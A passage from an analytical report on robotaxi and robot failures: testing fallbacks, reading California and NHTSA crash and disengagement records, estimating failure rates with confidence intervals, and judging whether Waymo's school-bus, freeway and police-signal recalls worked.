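China suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles after the Wuhan event, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so one operator's fault also held back its rivals. According to 凤凰网, a late draft of the country's new safety standard requires vehicles to respond sensibly using their own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The published standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers when vehicles start minimal-risk strategies and how they carry them out, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national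 standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

Crowds can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled around San Francisco's fireworks. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several had run out of charge. Waymo's repair for dark traffic signals would not have helped those cars. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union describes lines of robotaxis all stopping when the first one can't decide what to do.

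### Testing the fallback

A fallback needs its own tests, because ordinary driving rarely triggers it.

| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | On a closed track, cut the link in a fast lane, in a junction and halfway through a remote instruction; restore it after a second, a minute and ten minutes | The vehicle reaches a safe place using its own sensors, and discards instructions from before the cut |
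| Wrong human answer | Answer "No" for a bus with flashing lights, or "clear" for a blocked lane | The vehicle stays put or asks someone else when its own evidence strongly disagrees |
| Many simultaneous requests | Replay a busy evening's requests at two and five times the normal rate, with the usual number of staff | No car waits beyond a set limit without switching to another safe fallback |
| Blocked place to stop | Fill the stopping places along a route, some of them with other robotaxis | The vehicle finds another place, or stops where it blocks least, without circling |

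The time limit in the third test depends on where the car is waiting. Two minutes may be acceptable in a quiet side street but not in front of a fire station. The fallback used when time runs out must work without an assistant, or the car will rejoin the queue for help.

Testers should also combine the conditions, since one event can cause several of them. The San Francisco power cut knocked out the traffic lights and also hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. A realistic test would cut some of the links and raise the number of requests at the same time. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that operators rehearse with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where agencies request it, on the road.

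A company needs to measure separately how often its assistants give wrong answers. It can mix recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work, with no real car connected, and count the mistakes. It should report results for hard scenes, such as a half-hidden stop arm, separately. It should repeat the count during a simulated surge, when assistants have a long queue and less time for each question.

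## Estimating how often each failure occurs

A company that counts its remote assistants' wrong answers also has to count the questions they answered. Ten mistakes in 500 questions is a rate of 2%, while ten in 50,000 is 0.02%. Every failure pattern needs the same division:

rate = number of failures / exposure

Exposure is the number of miles, hours, attempts or encounters in which the failure could have happened. The most useful unit is usually the one closest to the condition that triggers the failure. For example, a robotaxi can illegally pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. Illegal passes per mile therefore depend partly on how many school buses run in the city, so illegal passes per stopped bus encountered are a better measure of how well the software performs. Public records often give a count of failures or a measure of exposure, but seldom both in matching units.

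### What each kind of record counts

| Record | What triggers it | Who gives the cause | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports, now abolished | Automated driving ends during a test because of a failure or for safety | The company, in its own words | Test miles, not split by type of road |
| California's replacement reports, from 2026 | A system failure, an immobilised vehicle or hard braking | The company | Miles in testing and in commercial service |
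| NHTSA crash reports | A crash above a threshold of severity or damage | Nobody; the company describes what happened | None |
| Recall filings | The maker decides that a safety defect exists | The maker, if it fills in the field | Vehicles, not miles |
| Company safety data | Whatever the company chooses to count | The company | Usually miles |
| Robot operating logs | A deployment, an attempt or a breakdown | The crew or the engineers | Deployments, attempts or hours |

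California's disengagement reports are the largest of these collections with a known mileage. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports exclude simulation, testing in other states and all operations under a deployment permit, which is the permit commercial services use. The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

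The rate at which test drivers take over from the software depends partly on which takeovers a company chooses to report. Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles each, and each company's drivers take over 50 times, but only ten of those takeovers are necessary. If the first company reports every takeover and the second reports only the necessary ones, their rates are 500 and 100 per million miles. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their guidance on safety arguments for autonomous systems, note that some manufacturers did leave out takeovers they considered unnecessary.

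Trends are also hard to interpret. The lowest disengagement rate of any manufacturer in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Better software may explain the fall, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the rate also drops when drivers come to trust a vehicle or when a company moves its tests from crowded streets to motorways. They add that the reports probably understate sensor failures, because another part of the system often makes up for a failed sensor, so nobody takes over.

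*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) found that test drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements it analysed, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution.

NHTSA's crash reports have firmer criteria. Under a standing order amended in April 2025, named companies must report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at the time or within the 30 seconds before. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), they must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to a tow-away if the vehicle has an ADS. ADS companies must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000,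 if their vehicle was the only one involved, or if their vehicle hit something.

Some of the failures described in this report are missing from the crash data because they fall below these thresholds. If a robotaxi stops needlessly in traffic and another car bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company doesn't have to report the crash. Companies don't have to report near misses either, because NHTSA judged that this would add too much work. They also no longer file a report for a month without crashes, so an outsider can't tell whether a company had no crashes to report or failed to report them. The older rules covered more minor crashes, so a drop in reports after the change isn't evidence that the vehicles crashed less.

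Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the amended order for doing little about companies that under-report. NHTSA describes the order as a way to find defects early, not to produce normalised figures. NHTSA kept the reporting thresholds in May 2026, but they may change again because it plans to turn the order into a permanent rule.

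### What California's 2026 rules change

California is phasing in rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that drop disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The old text, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only deactivations that followed a detected failure or that safe operation required. If the department's description didn't match its own rule, companies may well have differed on what to count too.

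Companies now report system failures instead of disengagements. A test driver's takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes takeovers by nervous drivers, but it may also exclude some of the most important errors. For example, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas acted on an overconfident forecast even though nothing had broken. Companies asked for this measure, and whether they would count that error as a malfunction depends on how they read the definition.

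The other new records could catch some of these cases. The February 2026 proposal defines a braking event as a vehicle slowing by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Software can find these events in the logs without anyone judging whether the braking was justified, and investigators can then replay them. But the proposal covers braking only during testing, and the 35 mph minimum excludes many city streets. Companies must also report when driverless vehicles become immobilised and how many miles they travel, so outsiders should be able to calculate a rate per mile for the stalls that San Francisco had to count by hand.

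From 1 July 2026, police can issue notices for traffic violations by driverless vehicles, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal news site. The notices should create a record when a robotaxi runs a red light without hitting anyone, if an officer sees it.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* also requires more detail on causes. A company applying to test without a driver must describe every factor that contributed to each system failure in the previous year. Companies still write these descriptions themselves, without a common list of causes or independent classification.

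### Three studies whose results can't be averaged

Three studies of California's records all seem to measure which part of the software fails most. One attributes 41% of disengagements to planning, another puts 54% in a "safety protocol" group, and the third finds no vehicle-system problem behind any of 41 disengagements.

The 41% figure is from *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020), as reported by Tang and colleagues, whose survey counts poor localisation as a planning discrepancy. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites the same study as attributing 35% of disengagements to planning, 26% to hardware and software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. It also cites the study as finding that people initiated 25% of disengagements, but the highlights published with the study describe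 human-initiated disengagements as the more likely kind. The original tables are therefore the better source for any of these figures.

The 54% comes from *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024). Ward collected 6,584 disengagement reports for 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions, because each company tends to reuse its own template. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into eight clusters by their wording, and Ward named each cluster based on its most common words. He then assigned each report to the cluster that contained its description. The largest cluster, "safety protocol deviations", had 3,566 reports.

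Since each description stands for 21 reports on average, a company that files the same sentence a thousand times can determine which cluster is largest. The cluster's name also covers very different faults, including hardware, maps, perception and localisation. When Ward divided the cluster further, he attributed 1,926 of its reports, or 29% of all reports, to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. The 29% is more useful than the 54% because it measures a specific mechanism, although the only evidence for it is the companies' own descriptions.

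Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the vehicle had been driving itself, and found a disengagement in 41 of them.

| Cause of the disengagement | Number |
|---|---|
| Test driver's precaution | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the automated vehicle | 3 |
| Planned test | 2 |
| Test driver's error | 1 |

They conclude that none of the 41 resulted from a problem with perception, hardware or software. But in three cases the vehicle made an unwanted movement, so there was presumably a problem somewhere. If those three count, the share is 7%, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 2% to 20%. A precaution can also be a sensible response to an unrecorded planning error.

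The average of 41%, 54% and 0% is about 32%, which is not a meaningful estimate because the three studies count different things. The first counts disengagements of all kinds, the second counts reports weighted by how often companies reuse their templates, and the third counts only disengagements that were part of a crash. Test drivers are there to prevent software errors from causing crashes, so if they do this well, crash records will contain few of these errors, however common they are.

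Shares would be misleading even if the categories matched. Suppose a fleet has 60 perception failures and 40 planning failures per million miles, so planning accounts for 40%. If engineers halve the perception failures, planning's share rises to 57% although the planner hasn't changed. Someone who tracks only shares might conclude that the planner had got worse.

Another ranking, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), puts prediction first, with 24% of the disengagements whose cause was known, followed by planning at 21% and perception and system faults at 17% each. The report warns that the disengagement descriptions are too limited to reveal root causes. The most common term in them, "perception discrepancy", has no settled meaning, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving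 AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), which attempted to turn disengagement reports into scenarios, found that most contain too little information to reconstruct what happened. These reports alone therefore can't be used to replay an event with one error corrected.

### What a small number of events can show

If a system has never failed in some way, its failure rate is not necessarily zero. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

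*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The resulting 95% upper bound applies to miles as well as trials.

| Record with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 robot-arm trials | 14% (3/*N* gives 15%) |
| 450 deployments | 0.7% |
| 50,000 miles | 1 in 17,000 miles |
| 500,000 miles | 1 in 170,000 miles |

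The last two rows show the minimum test distances for light and heavy vehicles at each stage before commercial service, from California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Testing over these distances can reveal common failures, but a company could easily complete it without encountering a rare one.

When failures have occurred, the rate estimated from their count is still uncertain. If a fleet records 11 events in a million miles, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 5.5 to 19.7. With an expected number of 5.5, the fleet would record 11 or more events only 2.5% of the time, and with 19.7 it would record 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The true rate could therefore be half the observed rate or nearly twice it.

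Song and colleagues give each company's crashes and test miles for 2015–2019, from which the intervals below follow.

| Company | Crashes | Test miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 95 | 1,420,360 | 67 | 54–82 |
| Zoox | 4 | 100,023 | 40 | 11–102 |
| Waymo | 63 | 4,122,878 | 15 | 12–20 |
| Apple | 1 | 88,283 | 11 | 0.3–63 |

Apple has the lowest rate, but one crash is too few to show that its true rate is lower than any of the others. Chance can't explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo, but the gap doesn't prove that Cruise's software was worse. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in Santa Clara County, and the interval doesn't account for differences between roads.

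The calculation also assumes that events are independent. Seven of the 13 times Waymo's vehicles drove into freeway construction zones happened on one day in one region. If one unusual closure caused all seven, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, and the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

Sometimes an analyst can take the number of failures from one record and the exposure from another. Waymo's filing on chains, gates and similar barriers lists 16 collisions up to December 2024 but no mileage. A 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Together, these figures give a rate of about one collision per 3.5 million miles, with an interval from 2.2 to 6.2 million. The estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly,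 some of the cars may have had test drivers, and the filing leaves out chains that the software missed but the car didn't hit because they weren't in its path. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had only about a 1.4% chance of including such a collision.

Engineers can shorten the required testing if they already have good evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose a vehicle's failure rate is either one per million miles or one per 10,000, and the vehicle drives 20,000 miles without failing. An engineer who initially gave the better rate a 90% chance should raise that to 98%, while one who gave it 10% should raise it to 45%. Because the result depends so much on the initial estimate, that estimate needs its own evidence, such as component tests.

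Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more cautious version of this method. The analyst states only a partial belief, for example that the rate is below one in 10,000 miles with 90% probability, and then assumes the least favourable case consistent with it. They add that all the test miles must come from the same version of the software. Robotaxi companies update their software often, so miles driven before an update count fully only if the company can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

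### What robot logs add

Robots outside the road system have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash reports, so the evidence depends on operators who publish their logs. The roughly 450 deployments that Thierauf and Scheutz used for their taxonomy come from *Sentry*, an underwater vehicle. Each deployment is a clear unit of exposure, so if a fault occurred in 11 of them, its rate would be 2.4%, with an interval of about 1.2% to 4.4%. A fault that never appeared could still affect up to 0.7% of deployments. These rates would apply to *Sentry*, with its own crew and type of mission, and not to underwater vehicles in general.

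A deployment can also be too coarse a unit. A vehicle that surveys the seabed for 20 hours has more chances to fail than one that surfaces after two, so operators should also record hours. Crew reports may also omit faults that the vehicle corrected by itself, although engineers would want to find these before they cause a lost mission.

Warehouse robots repeat similar tasks so often that even rare failures can be counted. Amazon has published causes of failure for its stowing robot, which packs items into fabric shelves and had made more than 500,000 stows in one of the company's warehouses by 2025. A fault that affects one stow in 10,000 would occur about 50 times in 500,000 stows, and the interval for 50 events is 37 to 66, which is narrow enough to help decide which faults to fix first. The same fault would probably never appear in a laboratory study with 20 trials per task. But the stowing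 robot works with fixed shelves, known lighting and staff who can step in, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of a robot in a kitchen.

This problem had already appeared in Carlson and Murphy's 2005 review of ground robots. They combined ten studies of 15 models used in search and rescue or military work, and found an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. Effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings) caused half of the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54% in another. Averaging these shares would be as misleading as averaging the California ones. The failure rates are for robots more than 20 years old and are not estimates for current ones, but each is reported with its exposure in hours, which many newer papers omit.

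### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A fair comparison with human drivers needs the same kinds of crash, on similar roads, counted in the same way. The early California data met none of these conditions. Across all the companies, Song and colleagues calculate 28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.4 for US passenger cars in 2018. They warn against using these figures to compare automated vehicles with human drivers, because test drivers were still intervening. Testing companies also had to report minor bumps that ordinary drivers often settle without telling the police. In 155 of the recorded impacts, the other road user hit the automated vehicle, but the automated vehicle may still have been at fault, for example if it braked for no reason.

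Such data can support widely different conclusions. Song and colleagues cite an earlier study that used 42 crashes and estimated that automated vehicles were between 15 and 4,000 times worse than human drivers.

Driverless operation removes one of these problems because no test driver can prevent a crash. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Counting only crashes with injuries also makes it harder to miss cases, because injuries leave more records than minor damage does. The results end in January 2025, and Waymo has since moved onto freeways and into new cities, so they don't describe its present fleet.

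Waymo operates the cars, employs the researchers and chose which outcomes to publish. Outsiders can check its crashes against NHTSA's reports, but Waymo supplies those too, which is why the criticism by Consumer Reports matters. Waymo is also the only source for the mileage. The human benchmark is an estimate, because many people never report minor injuries and robotaxis don't drive on the same mix of streets at the same hours as everyone else. An error of 20 or 30% in the benchmark would not remove a difference of 85%, but it could reverse a small one.

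Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. By the 3/*N* rule, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than this average. If one death occurred, it would need about 395 million. A fleet can therefore have strong evidence that it causes fewer injuries before it has driven enough miles to show whether it causes fewer deaths.

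### How a safer fleet can repeat one error

A total crash rate is the sum of the rates for all the patterns that lead to crashes. The table gives invented figures for a fleet that has fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but is worse in one respect.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction, drink and speeding | 2.5 | 0 |
| Hitting a barrier that a person would notice | 0.01 | 0.2 |
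| Everything else | 1.49 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4 | 0.8 |

The fleet has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers but hits barriers 20 times as often. Comparing only total crashes would hide the barrier error, yet fixing it would prevent a quarter of the fleet's remaining injury crashes. Human drivers' mistakes vary more than those of identical cars, which all make the same mistake in the same conditions.

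Some errors don't enter the crash comparison. None of Waymo's 16 barrier collisions injured anyone, and the robotaxi that passed the school bus in Austin hit nothing. If each of 1,000 robotaxis met a stopped school bus once a week and illegally passed 0.1% of them, the fleet would make about 52 illegal passes a year but might not hit a child for many years. Its injury rate would look low throughout, even though no regulator would accept the illegal passes.

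A regulator therefore needs the overall crash rate to help decide whether the fleet should be on the road, and a rate for each pattern, per encounter if possible, to help decide what the company must repair. Outsiders can rarely calculate the rates for individual patterns. The table below gives the best available figures for failures described in this report. Several have no rate because nobody has published the exposure data.

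| Failure pattern | Best available rate | Exposure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits a chain, gate or similar barrier | About 1 per 3.5 million miles | Up to 56.7 million Waymo miles | Low; the two records don't match exactly |
| Robotaxi responds wrongly after hitting a person low on the ground | 1 per 10–100 million miles | Cruise's own estimate after one event | Very low |
| Robotaxi enters a freeway construction zone | None; 13 events | Number of zones encountered unknown | No basis for a rate |
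| Robotaxi crosses a lane line unnecessarily near an intersection | None; 62 cases | Zoox's filing gives no miles | No basis for a rate |
| Robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | None | Number of buses encountered unknown | No basis for a rate |
| Driver-assistance system gives no timely warning of poor visibility | None; nine incidents reviewed | 3.2 million Teslas, but encounters with glare or fog unknown | No basis for a rate |
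| Robotaxi stands still for two minutes or more in a power cut | About two stops per car | 829 Waymo cars over 11 hours | Fair for that day, though it includes ordinary congestion |
| Planner makes too little allowance for uncertainty | At most 1 per 1,250 miles, the rate for crashes and near misses of all kinds | Simulated driving with 2019 software | Very low for real roads |
| Robot arm fails to clean a dish in familiar conditions | 13% of attempts | About 50 trials of one model | Low |
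| Ground robot breaks down in the field | 1 per 6–20 hours | Ten studies up to 2005 | Historical only |

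## Checking whether a repair held

A maker that knows how often a failure occurs can check whether a repair has made it rarer. Even when an update has been installed on every vehicle, it may fix only one of several causes or introduce a new fault. Waymo's vehicles passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes again after the company had finished repairs for both failures.

Checking a repair takes five steps:

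1. State the mechanism in terms that a log can confirm or rule out, not only the incident.
2. Test variants of the incident, including some in which the old behaviour was right.
3. Release the repair to a few machines first, and compare them with unrepaired ones in the same place and period.
4. Monitor for the same outcome whatever its cause, and classify each new case by mechanism.
5. Decide before the release how much exposure, with how few failures, will count as an improvement.

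For example, "a robotaxi passed a school bus" describes only the incident. The mechanism is that the robotaxi set off because its software had wrongly concluded that it was in the bus's way, and an engineer can look for that error in the logs.

### How long a fleet has to go without a failure

Suppose a fleet had 13 failures in a million freeway miles before a repair. By the 3/*N* rule, an unchanged failure rate becomes implausible at the 95% level once the repaired fleet has driven 3/13 of that distance, or about 230,000 miles, without a failure.

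This calculation treats 13 per unit as the exact earlier rate, but 13 may have been an unlucky count. Makers tend to start repairs after a bad spell, and a better one often follows even if they do nothing. To allow for chance in the earlier count, suppose that the repair changed nothing and the fleet then ran for *t* units. Each of the 13 failures was equally likely to fall anywhere in the 1 + *t* units, so the chance that all of them came before the repair is (1/(1 + *t*))¹³. Setting this to 5% gives 0.26 units.

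| Failures in one unit before the repair | Failure-free run needed if the earlier rate is exact | Run needed allowing for chance in the earlier count |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.23 units | 0.26 units |
| 3 | 1 unit | 1.7 units |
| 1 | 3 units | 19 units |

When a failure has happened only once, such as Zoox's drive into smoke, a fleet may need to drive many times its past mileage without a repeat to show that the repair worked. The evidence therefore has to come from tests that recreate the condition.

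A repair that only halves the failure rate is also hard to confirm. If a fleet had 13 failures in the unit before the repair, it would have to have five or fewer in the next unit for the drop to be convincing at the same level. A fleet whose rate had halved would average 6.5 failures per unit, and would have five or fewer only 37% of the time.

### School buses: a new forecast and an old rule

Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, a robotaxi that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gives this explanation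 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Testing the two features separately might not have revealed a fault, because the new predictions could have been more accurate on average and moving out of a bus's way is usually right. A manufacturer can look for such faults by replaying its logged school-bus encounters in a closed-loop simulation with each new release, then reviewing every encounter in which the car now starts moving earlier.

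Releasing software in stages limits the harm from a faulty update but may not reveal a rare fault early. Suppose a fleet encounters 3,000 school buses a week and mishandles one in 1,000. The whole fleet would have three failures a week, but a first stage with 5% of the cars would have only one about every seven weeks. Waymo's August release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first event Waymo later traced to it happened on 22 September.

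| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo finds the event through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a repair outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 19 December | A bus camera in Austin records another violation |
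| 12 January 2026 | A robotaxi passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the repair was adequate |

After the repair, the software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same update also changed other behaviour around school buses, so even a clear improvement couldn't be credited to the new priority alone.

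The evidence suggested more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. At least seven of those were not among Waymo's 12, perhaps because they had another cause or because Waymo counted differently. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. Any that occurred before the August release can't have come from the changed predictions.

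The Austin violation of 19 December could fit either explanation. In the video, the car slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying*. Waymo told the newspaper that it had collected data with the district on different patterns of bus lights. This suggests that its engineers were checking whether the software recognised the lights, which would be a perception problem. To tell which explanation applies, an investigator would check the log for whether the software had classified the car as being in the way. If so, the original defect has returned; otherwise the violation has a new cause, as the one on 12 January seems to have.

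### Did the school-bus repair lower the rate?

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. On a typical school calendar, the buses ran for about 13 weeks before the repair and five weeks from then until 12 January. If the first 19 violations came before the repair and the other five after it, the rate fell from about 1.5 a week to one. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about three times in ten. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but these counts are too small to confirm that or rule it out.

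NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete, and that it wants to "identify the causes" of those later incidents. The query is not a finding that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential.

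The repair may have helped even if most of the violations came after it, because the later period was much longer. Buses ran for about nine school weeks between the broad release of the faulty software and the repair, and for about 36 between the repair and the query. If the number of encounters per week stayed the same, a repair that cut violations per encounter by 70% would still leave slightly more violations after it than before.

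Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Together with NHTSA's finding, this suggests that the November repair achieved only part of the improvement. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, nearly all the incidents after the repair happened in the roughly 15 school weeks before the end of March. They could outnumber the incidents before the repair only if the weekly rate fell by no more than about 40% in that period. Later changes would then account for much of the improvement.

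The claim would be strong evidence if Waymo supported it with exposure data. There were about 20 school weeks from April to early November, so at Austin's earlier rate of one violation a week, that district alone should have recorded about 20. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, and the first known event didn't lead to one. According to Blad, Waymo told a local station in January that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. That figure isn't enough to calculate a rate without knowing how many of the buses had stopped with their signals on and how many encounters there have been since March.

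Testers can start with the definitions in an NHTSA information request to Waymo, which covers passing a bus that is preparing to load passengers, loading or unloading them, or finishing, and passing at any time with the stop arm out. They can combine each stage with conditions that might trigger the original failure mechanism, such as a robotaxi standing in the bus's path or an ambulance waiting behind it. To test for other causes, they can add unusual light patterns, a half-hidden stop arm and a wrong answer from remote assistance. They also need cases in which the bus driver has switched off the signals and is waiting for the robotaxi to move, because a robotaxi that stopped and never moved again would pass all the other tests.

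### Closed freeway lanes: a repair that seemed to work

Waymo's vehicles entered freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one did so on 11 April and five on 19 April, after passing signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures including better awareness of closures, according to its filing with NHTSA. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A better list of planned closures could have kept cars away from the Phoenix zones, but a car already beside a row of cones has to recognise that they mark a closed lane.

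The June repair addressed both causes Waymo had named, which were that vehicles failed to recognise construction zones and gave priority to other hazards. It also made vehicles slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and Waymo expanded the help remote staff can give there. Waymo began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

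The new recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 10 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed recall 26E086 the next day. That recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

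The published accounts don't establish whether the original defect returned. Driving into a marked construction zone could mean that the June update doesn't recognise every layout of signs and cones, or that a later update undid part of it. The failure involving the police manoeuvre is more likely to have a new cause. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Software that recognises cones and closure signs perfectly could still treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

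The June repair would probably have passed a simple test. If the unit of exposure is the 61 days of April and May, 0.23 units is two weeks, so a failure-free run starting on 25 June would have been long enough by 9 July. Accounts of the new recall mention no entries before October, although that doesn't prove there were none.

The test is too easy to pass because it treats the 13 spring entries as independent, though they happened on only three days. Counting each day as one event raises the required run to 61 days, which the fleet would have completed in late August. Also allowing for chance in the earlier count extends the run to about 104 days, until 7 October, when the autumn incidents may already have begun.

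The choice of period also changes the result:

| Period | Known entries | Entries per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 31 May | 13 | 6.4 |
| 25 June to 9 November | 11 | 2.4 |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | 8.3 |

The rate fell by 63% when measured from the return to freeways but rose by 29% when measured from 1 October, so someone who chose the period after seeing the events could report either a success or a failure. The best measure would be entries per closure encountered, because roadworks vary by season and Waymo's freeway mileage changed during the year, but neither figure is public.

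While Waymo stays off freeways, a month without freeway incidents is no evidence that the software has improved, because its cars aren't driving there. The count should start again when driverless freeway trips resume. The same applies to Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads, which kept its cars away from them.

Before those trips resume, testers can set up closures marked by signs alone, cones alone, a parked police car or a moving one. They should run each test with and without the closure in the map data. If the car stays out of the closed area only when the map data include the closure, the repair depends on someone reporting every closure in time.

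### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news item that summarises the filing, describes the collision of 8 May 2026. An officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

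The software probably stopped applying the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer who gave it. Keeping track of the officer's position for longer would not be enough to prevent this, because the software must also retain the instruction. Testers can have an officer signal a stop, drive a lorry between the officer and the car, and vary how long the officer stays hidden. The car should wait until someone signals it to go or a remote assistant confirms that police have stopped directing traffic. Testers can also have the officer leave while hidden, to check whether the car waits forever.

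Waymo began releasing the update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and completed it on 6 November. Its cars drove without the repair for at least four months after the crash. Neither account gives test results or the number of intersections with hand-directed traffic that the updated cars have crossed, so the recall doesn't show whether the repair Waymo installed works.

### Comparing recalls across operators

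Waymo's June 2026 construction-zone recall was the sixth for its fleet, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, so the two in November bring the total to eight. Zoox filed at least five between 2025 and July 2026. Grouping recalls by mechanism shows where different operators had similar failures.

| What recurred | Waymo | Zoox | Cruise | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
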